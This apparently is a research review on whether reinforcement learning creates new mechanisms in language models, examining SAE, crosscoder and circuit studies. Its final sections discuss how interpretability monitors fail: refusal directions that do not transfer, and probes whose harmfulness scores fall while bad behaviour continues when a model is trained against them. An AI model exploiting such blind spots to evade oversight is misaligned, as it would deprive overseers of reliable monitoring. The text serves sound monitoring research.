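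Comparing one year's model with the next doesn't do much to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers change several things at once. A new model may have more parameters, different pretraining data, more mid-training, better example answers and more time to work on each problem, as well as more reinforcement learning. Model size, for example, can affect how much reinforcement learning is needed. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

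In 2025, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the only model they tested with any real success on the medium Manufactoria puzzles, and that no model solved the hard ones. If a newer model solved the hard puzzles, researchers would need to sample its base model before crediting reinforcement learning, and they would need intermediate checkpoints to see when the ability appeared. The leading developers release neither for their strongest systems. Some models with public final weights also lack a released base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report, points out that this is true of Qwen3-32B.

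Developers could make the comparison privately, but until one publishes it, results from frontier models can show that training as a whole produced a new ability, but not which stage built the mechanism.

### A comparison that would separate the stages

Open models are weaker but more useful for this purpose. The research institute Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 later extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, according to its announcement, *Olmo 3*. Scores rose by more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

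That run shows that heavy training still helps, but it started from a model that had already had SFT, training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning. Most other long runs have the same problem:

| Run | Starting model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactoria, 1,000 steps | Instruction-tuned | About 1,150 |
| ProRL | Distilled | 16,000 |
| Largest run by Khatri and colleagues | After SFT | 100,000 |
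| Extended Olmo run | After SFT and RL | About 113,000 |
| R1-Zero | Base model | 100,000 |

(The processors differ, so the hours are only roughly comparable.)

A better experiment would begin with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model, which Ai2 has also trained with reinforcement learning alone. Researchers would choose puzzles whose length they can vary, and search the pretraining and mid-training data for the method of solving them. They could use the model's accuracy on short puzzles to estimate how often it should solve long ones, then sample it enough times that getting no correct answers would be unlikely at that rate. They would then train several copies well past the point where scores seem to level off, keeping the settings constant and saving checkpoints often.

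Checkpoints need to cover the whole training run. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a tool-using model for 1,000 steps and found that it outperformed its base model on some kinds of question but not others, even with 64 attempts. The pattern was the same at steps 850 and 1,000. This makes the result more reliable, but two checkpoints so late in training can't show how the ability developed.

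Researchers could give the base model and checkpoints from throughout the plateau the same small amount of help, such as a few worked examples or brief fine-tuning of a few parameters. If the base model then performed almost as well as the finished model, it must already have had most of the mechanism. If it didn't, but a checkpoint from late in the plateau did, reinforcement learning had probably added something important before the scores rose. The step-by-step accuracy test would help determine whether that was a new mechanism or just greater reliability.

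Researchers could also vary the amount of pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to intermediate pretraining checkpoints. Both pass@1 and pass@32 improved on GSM8K, which the paper presents as an expansion of the model's abilities, though 32 attempts are too few to rule out rare successes before reinforcement learning. Repeating this with the puzzles would show how much pretraining the late jump needs. If the jump occurred only in models that had already developed a particular component during pretraining, that would suggest post-training reuses the component. If the jump also occurred in earlier checkpoints that lacked the component, and the component was present and necessary after reinforcement learning, post-training must have built it.

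## Comparing the inside of a model before and after training

To show directly that reinforcement learning built a component, researchers have to find it in the trained model and show that the base model lacks it. The second step is harder, because the base model may have a weaker version of the component or represent the same thing in a slightly different direction. In the bracket example, researchers who found a count of enclosing brackets only in the trained model would still need to know whether their method could have found the count in the base model if it were there.

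### Making two models comparable

Training a separate SAE on each model and comparing the dictionaries works badly, because each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily and matching them afterwards introduces errors. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) instead trains a series of SAEs as the model changes, each continuing from the last. This makes old features easy to follow, but an SAE that starts with inherited features may be slow to learn new ones.

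Researchers can also train a single SAE on activations from all the checkpoints, so that each feature has the same direction in every checkpoint. A crosscoder also learns one list of features, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If the crosscoder uses a feature to reconstruct only the post-trained model's activations, that feature may be new.

These dictionaries list features without the connections between them. If training linked an existing adder to an existing multiplier, every feature could have a match in the base model even though the link was new. To find the link, researchers have to trace the circuit in both models and compare the connections.

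### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used the pooled approach, which they call Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and saved it every 50 steps up to step 600, which made thirteen checkpoints including the start. They then trained one SAE with 12,288 features on activations from all thirteen, froze it, and used it to describe each checkpoint. The drift of a feature *f* is the change in its average activation between the start and the final step *T*:

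$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

Most features barely drifted. Only about ten changed substantially, all in layer 27, near the model's output. Dictionaries for other layers showed much less movement. The largest drift in layer 6 was 0.013, compared with 0.060 in layer 27. Other tables in the paper give much larger drifts for individual features, so the sizes are only safe to compare within one analysis. About 86% of the total strengthening took place in the first 50 training steps.

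The strengthened features mostly respond to paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step and the symbols that mark off mathematical notation. The weakened ones respond more to the objects and units in the problem. Du and colleagues conclude that a short training run mainly changes how the model lays out its answer. Most of these features fit that conclusion, but one of the features strengthened most responds to arithmetic operators, which are part of the mathematics as well as its layout.

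To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added the strengthened directions to the starting model's activations. They scored answers in two ways. Strict scoring required the right answer inside the wrapper that training had rewarded, such as a pair of answer tags, while format-blind scoring accepted the right answer in any format.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-blind accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
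|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering random directions produced no similar peak, so the result depends on these particular features. According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but in this table it recovers slightly more than 100%. The confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems, on which the steered model got 23 strictly right and the trained model 21.

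This is good causal evidence about formatting. It is much weaker evidence about mathematical ability, because the run hardly improved that ability, so there was little new for researchers to look for. Format-blind accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, or four problems out of 120, which chance could easily explain.

The results also depended on the scoring method and steering strength. In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues used only scoring that ignored format, steered much more strongly, and concluded that the strengthened features were useless or harmful. But strict accuracy falls to zero at twice the best strength, so an attempt to steer a model can fail simply because the strength was wrong.

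### What the shared dictionary could miss

The starting model was instruction-tuned, so it had already gone through post-training. Anything built during that earlier training would count as old in this comparison. The study can test whether these 600 steps added something, but it can't show that pretraining supplied everything the finished model uses.

The dictionary also fails to explain 52% of the variation in the starting model's activations and 54% in the final checkpoint's. Du and colleagues point out that the figure hardly changes, which suggests that the dictionary describes both models about equally well. But it describes both poorly, and a new mechanism could be in the variation it doesn't explain.

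A more serious limitation is that the researchers trained the dictionary, and measured the main drifts, on the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. At that point a model may be preparing to start a numbered list or a line of algebra. It has not yet written a step such as 4 + 5 = 9, so a mechanism that carries the 9 into the next line could be inactive. The small drift is therefore much better evidence about how the model prepares to answer than about how it calculates.

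Pooling checkpoints can also dilute a feature that appears late in training. If a feature appeared only in the last two of thirteen checkpoints, and was active on 1% of prompts there, it would be active in about 0.15% of the pool. An SAE that can represent only a limited number of features might leave it out. The strengthened features from different kinds of sparse SAE, trained on the same activations, matched only loosely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with the 0.05 expected of random directions. The list of changed features therefore depends partly on which SAE is used.

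Testing the method on planted features would show how much it misses. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark for this purpose, in which researchers know by construction which features are new. The abstract presents it as a test of whether reinforcement learning can create novel features, but the paper reports no results from it. Without such results, the absence of new features in the main experiment is weak evidence that training created none.

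### Longer training and an arithmetic mechanism

The short run seemed to level off, but Du and colleagues attribute this to the steadily falling learning rate. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, format-blind accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the share of answers with the wrapper reached 98.3%. They describe the extra accuracy as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from the extra steps. The text describes restarting from the plateau, but the table labels the 30.0% row "base", and only 10.8% of that row's answers have the wrapper, which is close to the untrained model's 9.2% and far from the 53.3% reached by step 600. The comparison may therefore cover all of training, not just the extra steps. The thirteen checkpoints end at step 600, so the main feature comparison does not include the run with the larger gain.

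Du and colleagues selected features involved in the arithmetic itself, using four criteria that included high activity in the starting model's rare correct answers and a large role late in written solutions. Switching off these features in the trained model lowered format-blind accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only about two points. Switching off a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

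The trained model's arithmetic therefore depends fairly specifically on these features. But holding the same features at a fixed level in the starting model raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stay active throughout the solution in the trained model, but their activity fades as the starting model writes.

Despite the failed transplant, the features can't be new, because they were selected partly for being used in the starting model's correct answers. Anything new would have to be whatever keeps them active. Holding a feature at a constant level is also a crude imitation of a computation that may use it only at some tokens. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids, which used the trained model to choose when to steer, recovered much more of the gain.

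Other ways of eliciting the ability worked better too. In a separate comparison by Du and colleagues, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model from 39.6% to 74.8% on GSM8K, almost matching the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%. So prompting recovered about 97% of the gain on the easy problems and 36% on the hard ones. The remainder on MATH-500 is a better place to look for a new mechanism than the formatting features are. (The causal results also come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Similar ablations at 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive.)

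### Crosscoders and features that only look new

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* uses crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with SFT. The researchers trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with GRPO and one by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. A crosscoder then learned a shared list of features for each trained model and its base model. To measure how far a feature belongs to the trained model, they compared the sizes of its directions in the two models:

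$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\lVert W^{\text{trained}} \rVert}{\lVert W^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert W^{\text{trained}} \rVert}$$

This score, the normalised relative norm, is 0.5 for an equally shared feature and 1 for a feature found only in the trained model. After both kinds of training, most features were near 0.5. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and some close to 1, while reinforcement learning (RL) produced very few at either extreme. A three-model crosscoder, which learned one list of features for the base, SFT and RL models together, showed the same difference between SFT and RL.

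Before treating a score of 1 as a new feature, it helps to look at how a crosscoder learns. Training minimises the error in reconstructing both models plus a penalty for using features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\lVert a^{(i)}-\hat{a}^{(i)}\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_k f_k\sum_i \lVert W_k^{(i)}\rVert$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the activation of model *i*, $\hat{a}^{(i)}$ is its reconstruction, $f_k$ is the activity of feature *k*, and $W_k^{(i)}$ is that feature's direction in model *i*. The penalty keeps the description simple, but it can erase a weak feature from one of the models.

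For a single feature with true strength *a* in a given model, reconstructing it at strength *r* gives a loss of $(a-r)^2 + \beta r$, which is lowest at $r = a - \beta/2$, or at zero if *a* is smaller than β/2. With β at 2, the value used in the study, a feature with strength 5 in the trained model shrinks to 4. If its strength in the base model is 0.9, it shrinks to 0 there. The score is then exactly 1, as if the base model had no such feature, although the true strengths would give about 0.85. Real features overlap and compete, so this example only illustrates the bias, but it shows how an old feature that training made stronger can look like a new one.

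A crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two, one for each model. The penalty adds up the sizes of a feature's directions across both models, so the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two single-model features that are active together. The split pair would look like one feature that training had deleted and another that it had created.

Minder and colleagues published a correction for these artefacts in 2025. For each apparently new feature, they measured how much its direction would help explain the base model's activations. If it helps about as much as it does in the trained model, the feature isn't new. They also replaced the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. A shared feature counts once towards this limit and a split pair counts twice, so training favours keeping the feature whole. The change also stops weak features from shrinking to zero.

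*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* uses the uncorrected penalty and reports no such check. The artefacts tend to exaggerate the number of new features, so the low count for reinforcement learning is more believable than the high count for SFT. But the crosscoder may also have missed features, because it covered only the middle layer and its training text was half DeepSeek-R1 reasoning and half general text. A feature that mattered mainly in the RL model's own writing might rarely have been active in that text. R1's long solutions probably resemble those the SFT model learned to imitate, which would make the SFT model's features easier to find.

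The two training methods differed in more than their source of feedback. The learning rate was fifty times higher for SFT. Reinforcement learning lasted for one pass through the problems, or about 370 batches, which is short even compared with *Select and Improve*. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect how intensively the researchers trained each model.

The study also followed features across five checkpoints from each run. The fifty features most specific to the SFT model stayed largely the same, while those most specific to the RL model changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. Features may form and then disappear during reinforcement learning, but the turnover could also be partly due to the crosscoders. The researchers trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and describe no step for matching features between them. The high overlap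 for SFT suggests that the feature numbering carried over to some extent, but a direct check would be needed to rule out this explanation for the RL model.

### Do a few features control generalisation?

The same study looked for features that explain why training on mathematics also improved answers about science and common sense. The researchers took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the RL model across all five benchmarks. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

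Switching them off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions they had answered correctly, depending on the benchmark. Setting them to a high fixed level in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of their wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the base model had the necessary knowledge and lacked only a signal to use it.

These figures are hard to interpret because the base model had failed every question used in the test, so any change to its answers could only help. On OpenBookQA, where each question has four options, an intervention that merely made the model guess would correct about 25% of the answers. The intervention corrected 36.3% for the smaller model and 12.5% for the larger. The larger model's 55.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, is more impressive. The study reports no control with randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect came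 from simply disrupting the model.

Even if every correction was real, the result would be evidence for reuse only in the part of the computation that comes after these features. The researchers activated the features by hand in the base model, so the experiment can't show what activates them in the trained model.

### Attention heads that enter a circuit

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits rather than dictionaries. It looked mainly at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each connection in the network, the method estimates how much the output would change if the activation passing along it came from a contrasting prompt. The connections with the largest estimated effects make up the circuit. Park and colleagues call a head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

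Distillation and SFT added many such heads, and most of the ones SFT added stayed until the end of training. GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is weaker at math, GRPO added many more after step 500. Park and colleagues suggest that a weaker model has more to learn, though they present this only as a correlation.

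The evidence is too weak to call these attention heads "emergent". Training changes weights without adding parts, so every head already exists in the base model and can join the circuit just by rising above the cut-off. The researchers also traced the two circuits on different text, using the kind of opening a base model writes for the base model and openings like "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. A head that responds to this conversational style could appear in only one circuit even if its function hadn't changed.

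Their own interventions suggest that some of the heads already mattered before training. When they took heads that GRPO had added to the circuit and halved their activity in the base model, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 3.3%. That is a drop from four solved problems to one, so it might be chance. With the same change, its score on MATH rose from 56% to 63%. If both effects are real, these heads were already helping the base model on AIME and hurting it on MATH.

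The ablations of heads in trained models gave mixed results:

| Distilled model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Emergent | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Base circuit only | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% |
| 7 billion | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| 7 billion | Emergent | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
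| 7 billion | Base circuit only | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |

In the smaller model, switching off the emergent heads lowered scores most on the AIME exams, but switching off the other heads lowered them more on AMC. In the larger model, switching off the emergent heads improved both AIME scores. After SFT on Qwen2.5-Math, switching off about ten emergent heads brought scores close to zero. This result is not decisive, because switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions had the same effect on the smaller distilled model, and some heads are so important to the network that nothing works without them.

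Park and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with GRPO mostly re-optimises existing pathways, while SFT and distillation add new ones. Their evidence supports the claim that the methods differ in how many attention heads they change, but not yet the claim that they differ in whether they create new computations.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used a related method to measure the whole network at once. They compared four SFT models with versions of them that had been trained further. In the three pairs that used PPO or GRPO, the average estimated importance of a connection generally rose, and importance was less concentrated in a few connections. For example, average importance rose by about 13% in the Mistral pair on MATH problems, measured over the longest stretch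 of each answer. The fourth pair showed no consistent rise. It used DPO, which trains on stored pairs of better and worse answers instead of answers the model generates during training.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning activates dormant circuits, because sampling its own answers exposes a model to more varied situations. This is plausible, but an average over all connections would also rise if training had built new circuits. To keep the cases comparable, they analysed only questions that both models answered correctly. This excludes the problems that only the RL model could solve, where a new mechanism would matter most.

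### Retraining a text predictor as a diffusion model

None of these results shows whether the tools would detect a new mechanism. To test that, researchers need a form of training that should change the model's computation. Kong and colleagues studied such a case by comparing two ordinary language models with versions that other researchers had retrained for masked diffusion. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over several rounds and can use text on both sides of a gap, whereas an ordinary model can use only the text before it.

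Kong and colleagues used four tasks. Two depend mainly on earlier text, such as completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary". The other two depend on the whole answer fitting together. In Countdown, for example, the model has to reach 24 using 4, 6 and 8, which it can do with 6 * (8 − 4). For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 most important connections. The counts below are calculated from their overlap ratios. Depth is the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance, for Qwen2.5-7B and its diffusion version, Dream.

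| Task | Shared connections, Qwen pair | Shared connections, Llama pair | Depth, Qwen to Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 324 | 162 | 17.5 to 20.4 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 to 14.4 |
| Filling in a phrase | 367 | 35 | 13.7 to 3.8 |
| Countdown | 16 | 62 | 16.5 to 4.8 |

The method clearly detects a change. On Countdown, the Qwen pair shares almost none of its important connections, and the computation moves to much earlier layers. Ablations support this. Switching off the early components the method had identified lowered a diffusion model's accuracy on Countdown from 91.2% to 35.2%, while switching off the same number of other components left it at 89.4%. (Kong and colleagues don't say which of the two diffusion models this was. Both score below 50% on the full set of problems, so this test presumably used easier ones.) On the name task, the connections shared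 by both models mattered most. Removing them lowered accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 92.4% after removing an equal number of unshared connections.

Low overlap alone is poor evidence of a new mechanism, because the measurements are less consistent than these examples suggest. When Kong and colleagues changed the contrasting prompts in the name task, the number of shared connections rose from 324 to about 560 for the same two models. On the phrase task, the table shows a shift of about ten layers, but a separate check with two or four rounds of diffusion shows a shift of only about three. The Llama pair shares only 102 connections on the task of choosing a later year, even though that task should have needed little reorganisation.

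The study is a useful positive case for detecting large changes, because researchers know that retraining changed what the model can read and how it produces text. It is only a partial case for detecting new mechanisms, because they don't know in advance which computations retraining had to produce. Dream might solve Countdown with a new mechanism in its early layers, or with old components that now receive information from both directions.

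This circuit analysis also leaves out the most relevant problems. Dream solved about 1,190 of the 2,500 Countdown problems, and the original Qwen model solved about 590. The analysis used 500 of the 507 problems that both models solved, which excludes nearly 700 that only Dream solved. Comparing circuits on shared successes avoids confusing differences in ability with differences in method, but it limits the analysis to the problems where new mechanisms were least necessary.

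### How close the results come to a refutation

A refutation would have to combine several kinds of evidence about the same behaviour, and the table shows what each study contributes.

| Study | Model before training | Attempt to elicit the ability | Ablation after training | Counterpart in the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Steering, examples and repeated sampling often worked | Specific to arithmetic | The features were already active |
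| *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* | Mostly base models | Strengthening features helped | Scores fell, without a random control | Few features specific to RL |
| Park and colleagues | Base and instruction-tuned | Scaling heads had mixed effects | Mixed | The heads exist, with unclear functions |
| Zhang and colleagues | After SFT | None | None | Not examined |
| Kong and colleagues | Base models | None | Specific to the chosen components | Few shared connections on some tasks |

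No study here refutes the reuse view. The two that look most closely at features after reinforcement learning found mostly old ones. This supports reuse in short runs on familiar mathematics, but it isn't strong evidence for the general claim, because neither study showed that its method would detect a new feature, and the short run by Du and colleagues produced hardly any new ability. Kong and colleagues found the largest change, but they studied a different kind of training and didn't establish that the original models lacked the computations involved.

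The most promising sign of a new mechanism is the set of arithmetic features that stays active in the trained model but fades in the starting one. This could happen without a new mechanism, because the trained model writes in clear steps and each step might reactivate the same old features. Researchers could test this by feeding the trained model's solutions to the starting model one token at a time. If the arithmetic features then stay active, the difference comes from the text. If they still fade, something inside the trained model keeps them active, and researchers could trace that component, switch it off, and look for it in the starting model and its base model.

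## Whether interpretability tools built on base models fail as reinforcement learning grows

Researchers often fit an interpretability tool to one version of a model and then apply it to later versions, because training a large SAE takes a lot of compute and a probe needs labelled examples. Doing this also tests the reuse view, which implies that an SAE trained on the base model should keep working however long reinforcement learning lasts. But a tool can stop working even when training has built nothing new, so researchers need to examine how it fails before treating the failure as evidence of a new mechanism.

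### Three ways a tool can fail

Suppose researchers take a base-model SAE, a probe that detects harmful requests, and a steering direction that causes refusals, and apply all three to a post-trained model.

The features may have moved. Training can rotate a direction without changing what it represents or what it does, much as a city can renumber its bus routes without altering them. The probe's accuracy would then fall and the SAE's reconstructions would get worse. The usual measure of this is the fraction of variance unexplained,

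$$E = \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Refitting the tools on the new model should bring *E* back down.

Alternatively, a feature may stay where it was but no longer cause the behaviour. The probe would still score well, because the information is still there, but adding or removing the direction would no longer change what the model does.

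Finally, the behaviour may depend on something the tool has no entry for. The old features would still be active, so reconstruction could look normal even though the tool couldn't explain the behaviour. For example, if training added a feature that was active on 1% of tokens and accounted for 5% of the variance on those tokens, an SAE that missed it completely would raise *E* by only about 0.05 percentage points. A missing entry is the only one of these failures that would directly count against the reuse view, but average reconstruction error is the measure least likely to reveal it.

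### Base-model SAEs on chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues published the best-known transfer test in July 2024, in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, then replaced the activations in a middle layer of the chat model with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The base SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance and the chat SAE preserved 99.01%.

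These percentages make both SAEs look better than they are. The scale runs from the chat model's normal loss of 1.70 to 10.37, its loss when the activations are set to zero, and very few interventions are that destructive. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.13, a serious deterioration, would still score 95%. Kissane and colleagues call the zero baseline very unrealistic. The two SAEs differed more in variance explained, which was about 61% for the base SAE and 69% for the chat SAE.

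Transfer also failed for some unusually large activations, which base SAEs couldn't reconstruct. These made up under 1% of the total and mostly occurred at special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. For Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed altogether, apparently because chat training had changed that model's weights more than usual.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models and separated two causes of error. Giving the base model chat transcripts instead of pretraining text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same transcripts added another 2% to 3%. So most of the added error came from unfamiliar text, and a study that changes the text and the model together will overstate the effect of training.

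Galichin and colleagues also compared which features were active in each model on tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially. The features active in both made up between 10% and 50% of all those active in either. Each model has 100 active features per token, so the two share between 18 and 67 of them. The researchers call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. The overlap figures support recombination but can't rule out new concepts, because the researchers counted only features that were already in the base dictionary.

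Marks and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* as evidence that SAEs trained on a pretrained model work on the post-trained one. But the SAE in section 7.6 of that document was trained on a snapshot taken during post-training. Anthropic found that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, which shows that it kept working through one stretch of post-training, but not that an SAE trained on the base model would have worked.

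The same investigation also illustrates how behaviour can go unexplained while reconstruction looks normal. Several features for fake or fictional content had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, and suppressing features of this kind could make the model misbehave more often. Yet on an earlier snapshot, the activity of four such features only weakly predicted which runs would go wrong. The dictionary may have lacked the relevant features, but randomness in sampling could explain much of the weak prediction. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and features measured on a prompt are identical for all ten answers, so they can't explain why some of those answers go wrong and others don't.

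### Truthfulness carries over and refusal does not

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the truthfulness and refusal directions in the same models. They found the truthfulness direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, and found the refusal direction in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests.

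The truthfulness direction transferred very well from the Llama-3.1-8B base model to the instruct model. A probe built on the base model classified statements in the instruct model about as accurately as the instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points across six datasets. The base direction was also about as effective as the instruct model's own direction at flipping that model's answers between "true" and "false", so in this case the feature had stayed in place and still caused the behaviour.

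The results for refusal were very different. The table shows how often the instruct model refused harmful requests after the researchers removed a direction from its activations, and harmless requests after they added it.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
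| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

A single direction controls refusal in the instruct model almost completely, but an auditor who had only the base direction might have concluded that no such direction exists.

Part of the problem is that the base direction worked poorly even on the base model. That model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing the direction lowered this to 17%. It is hard to locate the cause of a behaviour that a model rarely shows. The SFT and instruct models in the table were also trained separately from the same base model, so they are not successive training stages. The SFT model was fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 data, while the instruct model is Meta's own.

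The refusal result isn't good evidence of a new mechanism either. Du, Li and colleagues report that refusal directions do transfer the other way, from post-trained models to base models. The base model must therefore already have some mechanism that turns the post-trained model's direction into a refusal. Post-training may mainly have changed what activates that mechanism.

Galichin and colleagues reached a similar result with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Using one base-model dictionary, they selected the 64 features most associated with harmful requests twice, once from the base model's activity and once from the chat model's. Only five features appeared in both sets. Removing the direction built from the chat model's set lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's set lowered it only to about 70%. So the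 dictionary contained useful features for refusal, but researchers who picked them by studying the base model would mostly have picked the wrong ones.

Even the better set only partly matched the chat model's refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.51, which accounts for about 26% of the direction's squared length. The remaining 74% may be irrelevant to refusal, spread over other entries, or missing from the dictionary.

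In the same study, Du, Li and colleagues also copied activations representing a fact from the base model into the post-trained one, which could almost always use them. Copying in the other direction often failed. They infer that the old representations still work and that post-training has added new ones. If they are right, a tool built on the base model could pass every transfer test and still miss the new ones, because such tests only check whether the old representations survive.

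A probe can also keep working while the model's use of the information changes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six open models and their post-trained versions could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers didn't, and post-training on average made the answers worse. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, several base models answered badly even though probes could recover the truth almost perfectly. Post-training improved the answers on this task.

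Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The models' answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages. The probes on the texts themselves changed little, so a monitor built on such a probe would have missed almost all of this large shift in the model's judgements.

### Tests after reinforcement learning

Most of these comparisons involve chat models, which receive lighter post-training than modern reasoning models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests a heavier change. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and to ordinary instruct models. The training prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill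 a person?", so alarming words alone didn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Post-training rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones about as well as before. A simple probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so a feature can move quite far before the probe fails, as long as the two groups of prompts stay far enough apart along that direction. A 35-degree rotation alone would preserve about 82% of the separation, and the probes kept between 88% and 98% of it in the distilled models.

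The probes' faults also persisted. On a separate test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Successful transfer shows only that a probe responds to the same thing in both models, which may not be what it is labeled as detecting.

Tsatsos couldn't extend the test to models trained with reinforcement learning alone, because the ones available for his base models had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, an angle of at most about one degree. A probe's success after such a small change is little evidence that it would work after a larger one.

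*SAEPO* (2026) includes a direct test after reinforcement learning. It uses a frozen SAE from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to help decide which parts of an answer deserve credit during training. The average cosine similarity between the SAE's reconstructions and the model's activations fell from 0.957 before training to 0.932 afterwards on mathematics, and from 0.952 to 0.945 on code. The models before and after training shared 94.3% of their frequently active features on mathematics and 96.6% on code.

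A cosine of *c* leaves at least 1 − *c*² of an activation's squared length unexplained. By that measure, the unexplained part grew by about a third, from roughly 8–9% to 11–13%, though *SAEPO* reasonably presents this as stability for its own purposes. The SAE also helped steer the training, which may have favoured changes the SAE could already describe. Du, Tang and colleagues likewise measured little drift in their short run, but their dictionary left about half of the variation unexplained throughout.

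Tools can fail much faster when training involves the tool itself. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) studies ways of training a model so that a probe can read its internal states. Probes matched to a model at one point in training fell almost to chance performance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation corrected about half of the drift, and the rest required a more complicated correction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes a model to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. The paper warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the bad behaviour continues, and tests probes that are updated as the model changes. Such failures could become a practical problem if developers include probes in the reward for reinforcement learning.

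In these studies, interpretability tools built on base models often still work after ordinary post-training and a small amount of reinforcement learning. None of the studies tests the tools after a very long reinforcement learning run. The results may not hold for much heavier post-training, which Marks and colleagues expect to make models less like their base models.

### The streetlight effect

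Good transfer results may also arise because researchers look only where the tools work. Marks and colleagues raise this problem about their own evidence and call it a form of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. Representations reused from pretraining may be systematically easier to interpret than those a model learns from scratch during post-training. If so, researchers will disproportionately study reused representations, which will make the persona account look better supported than it is.

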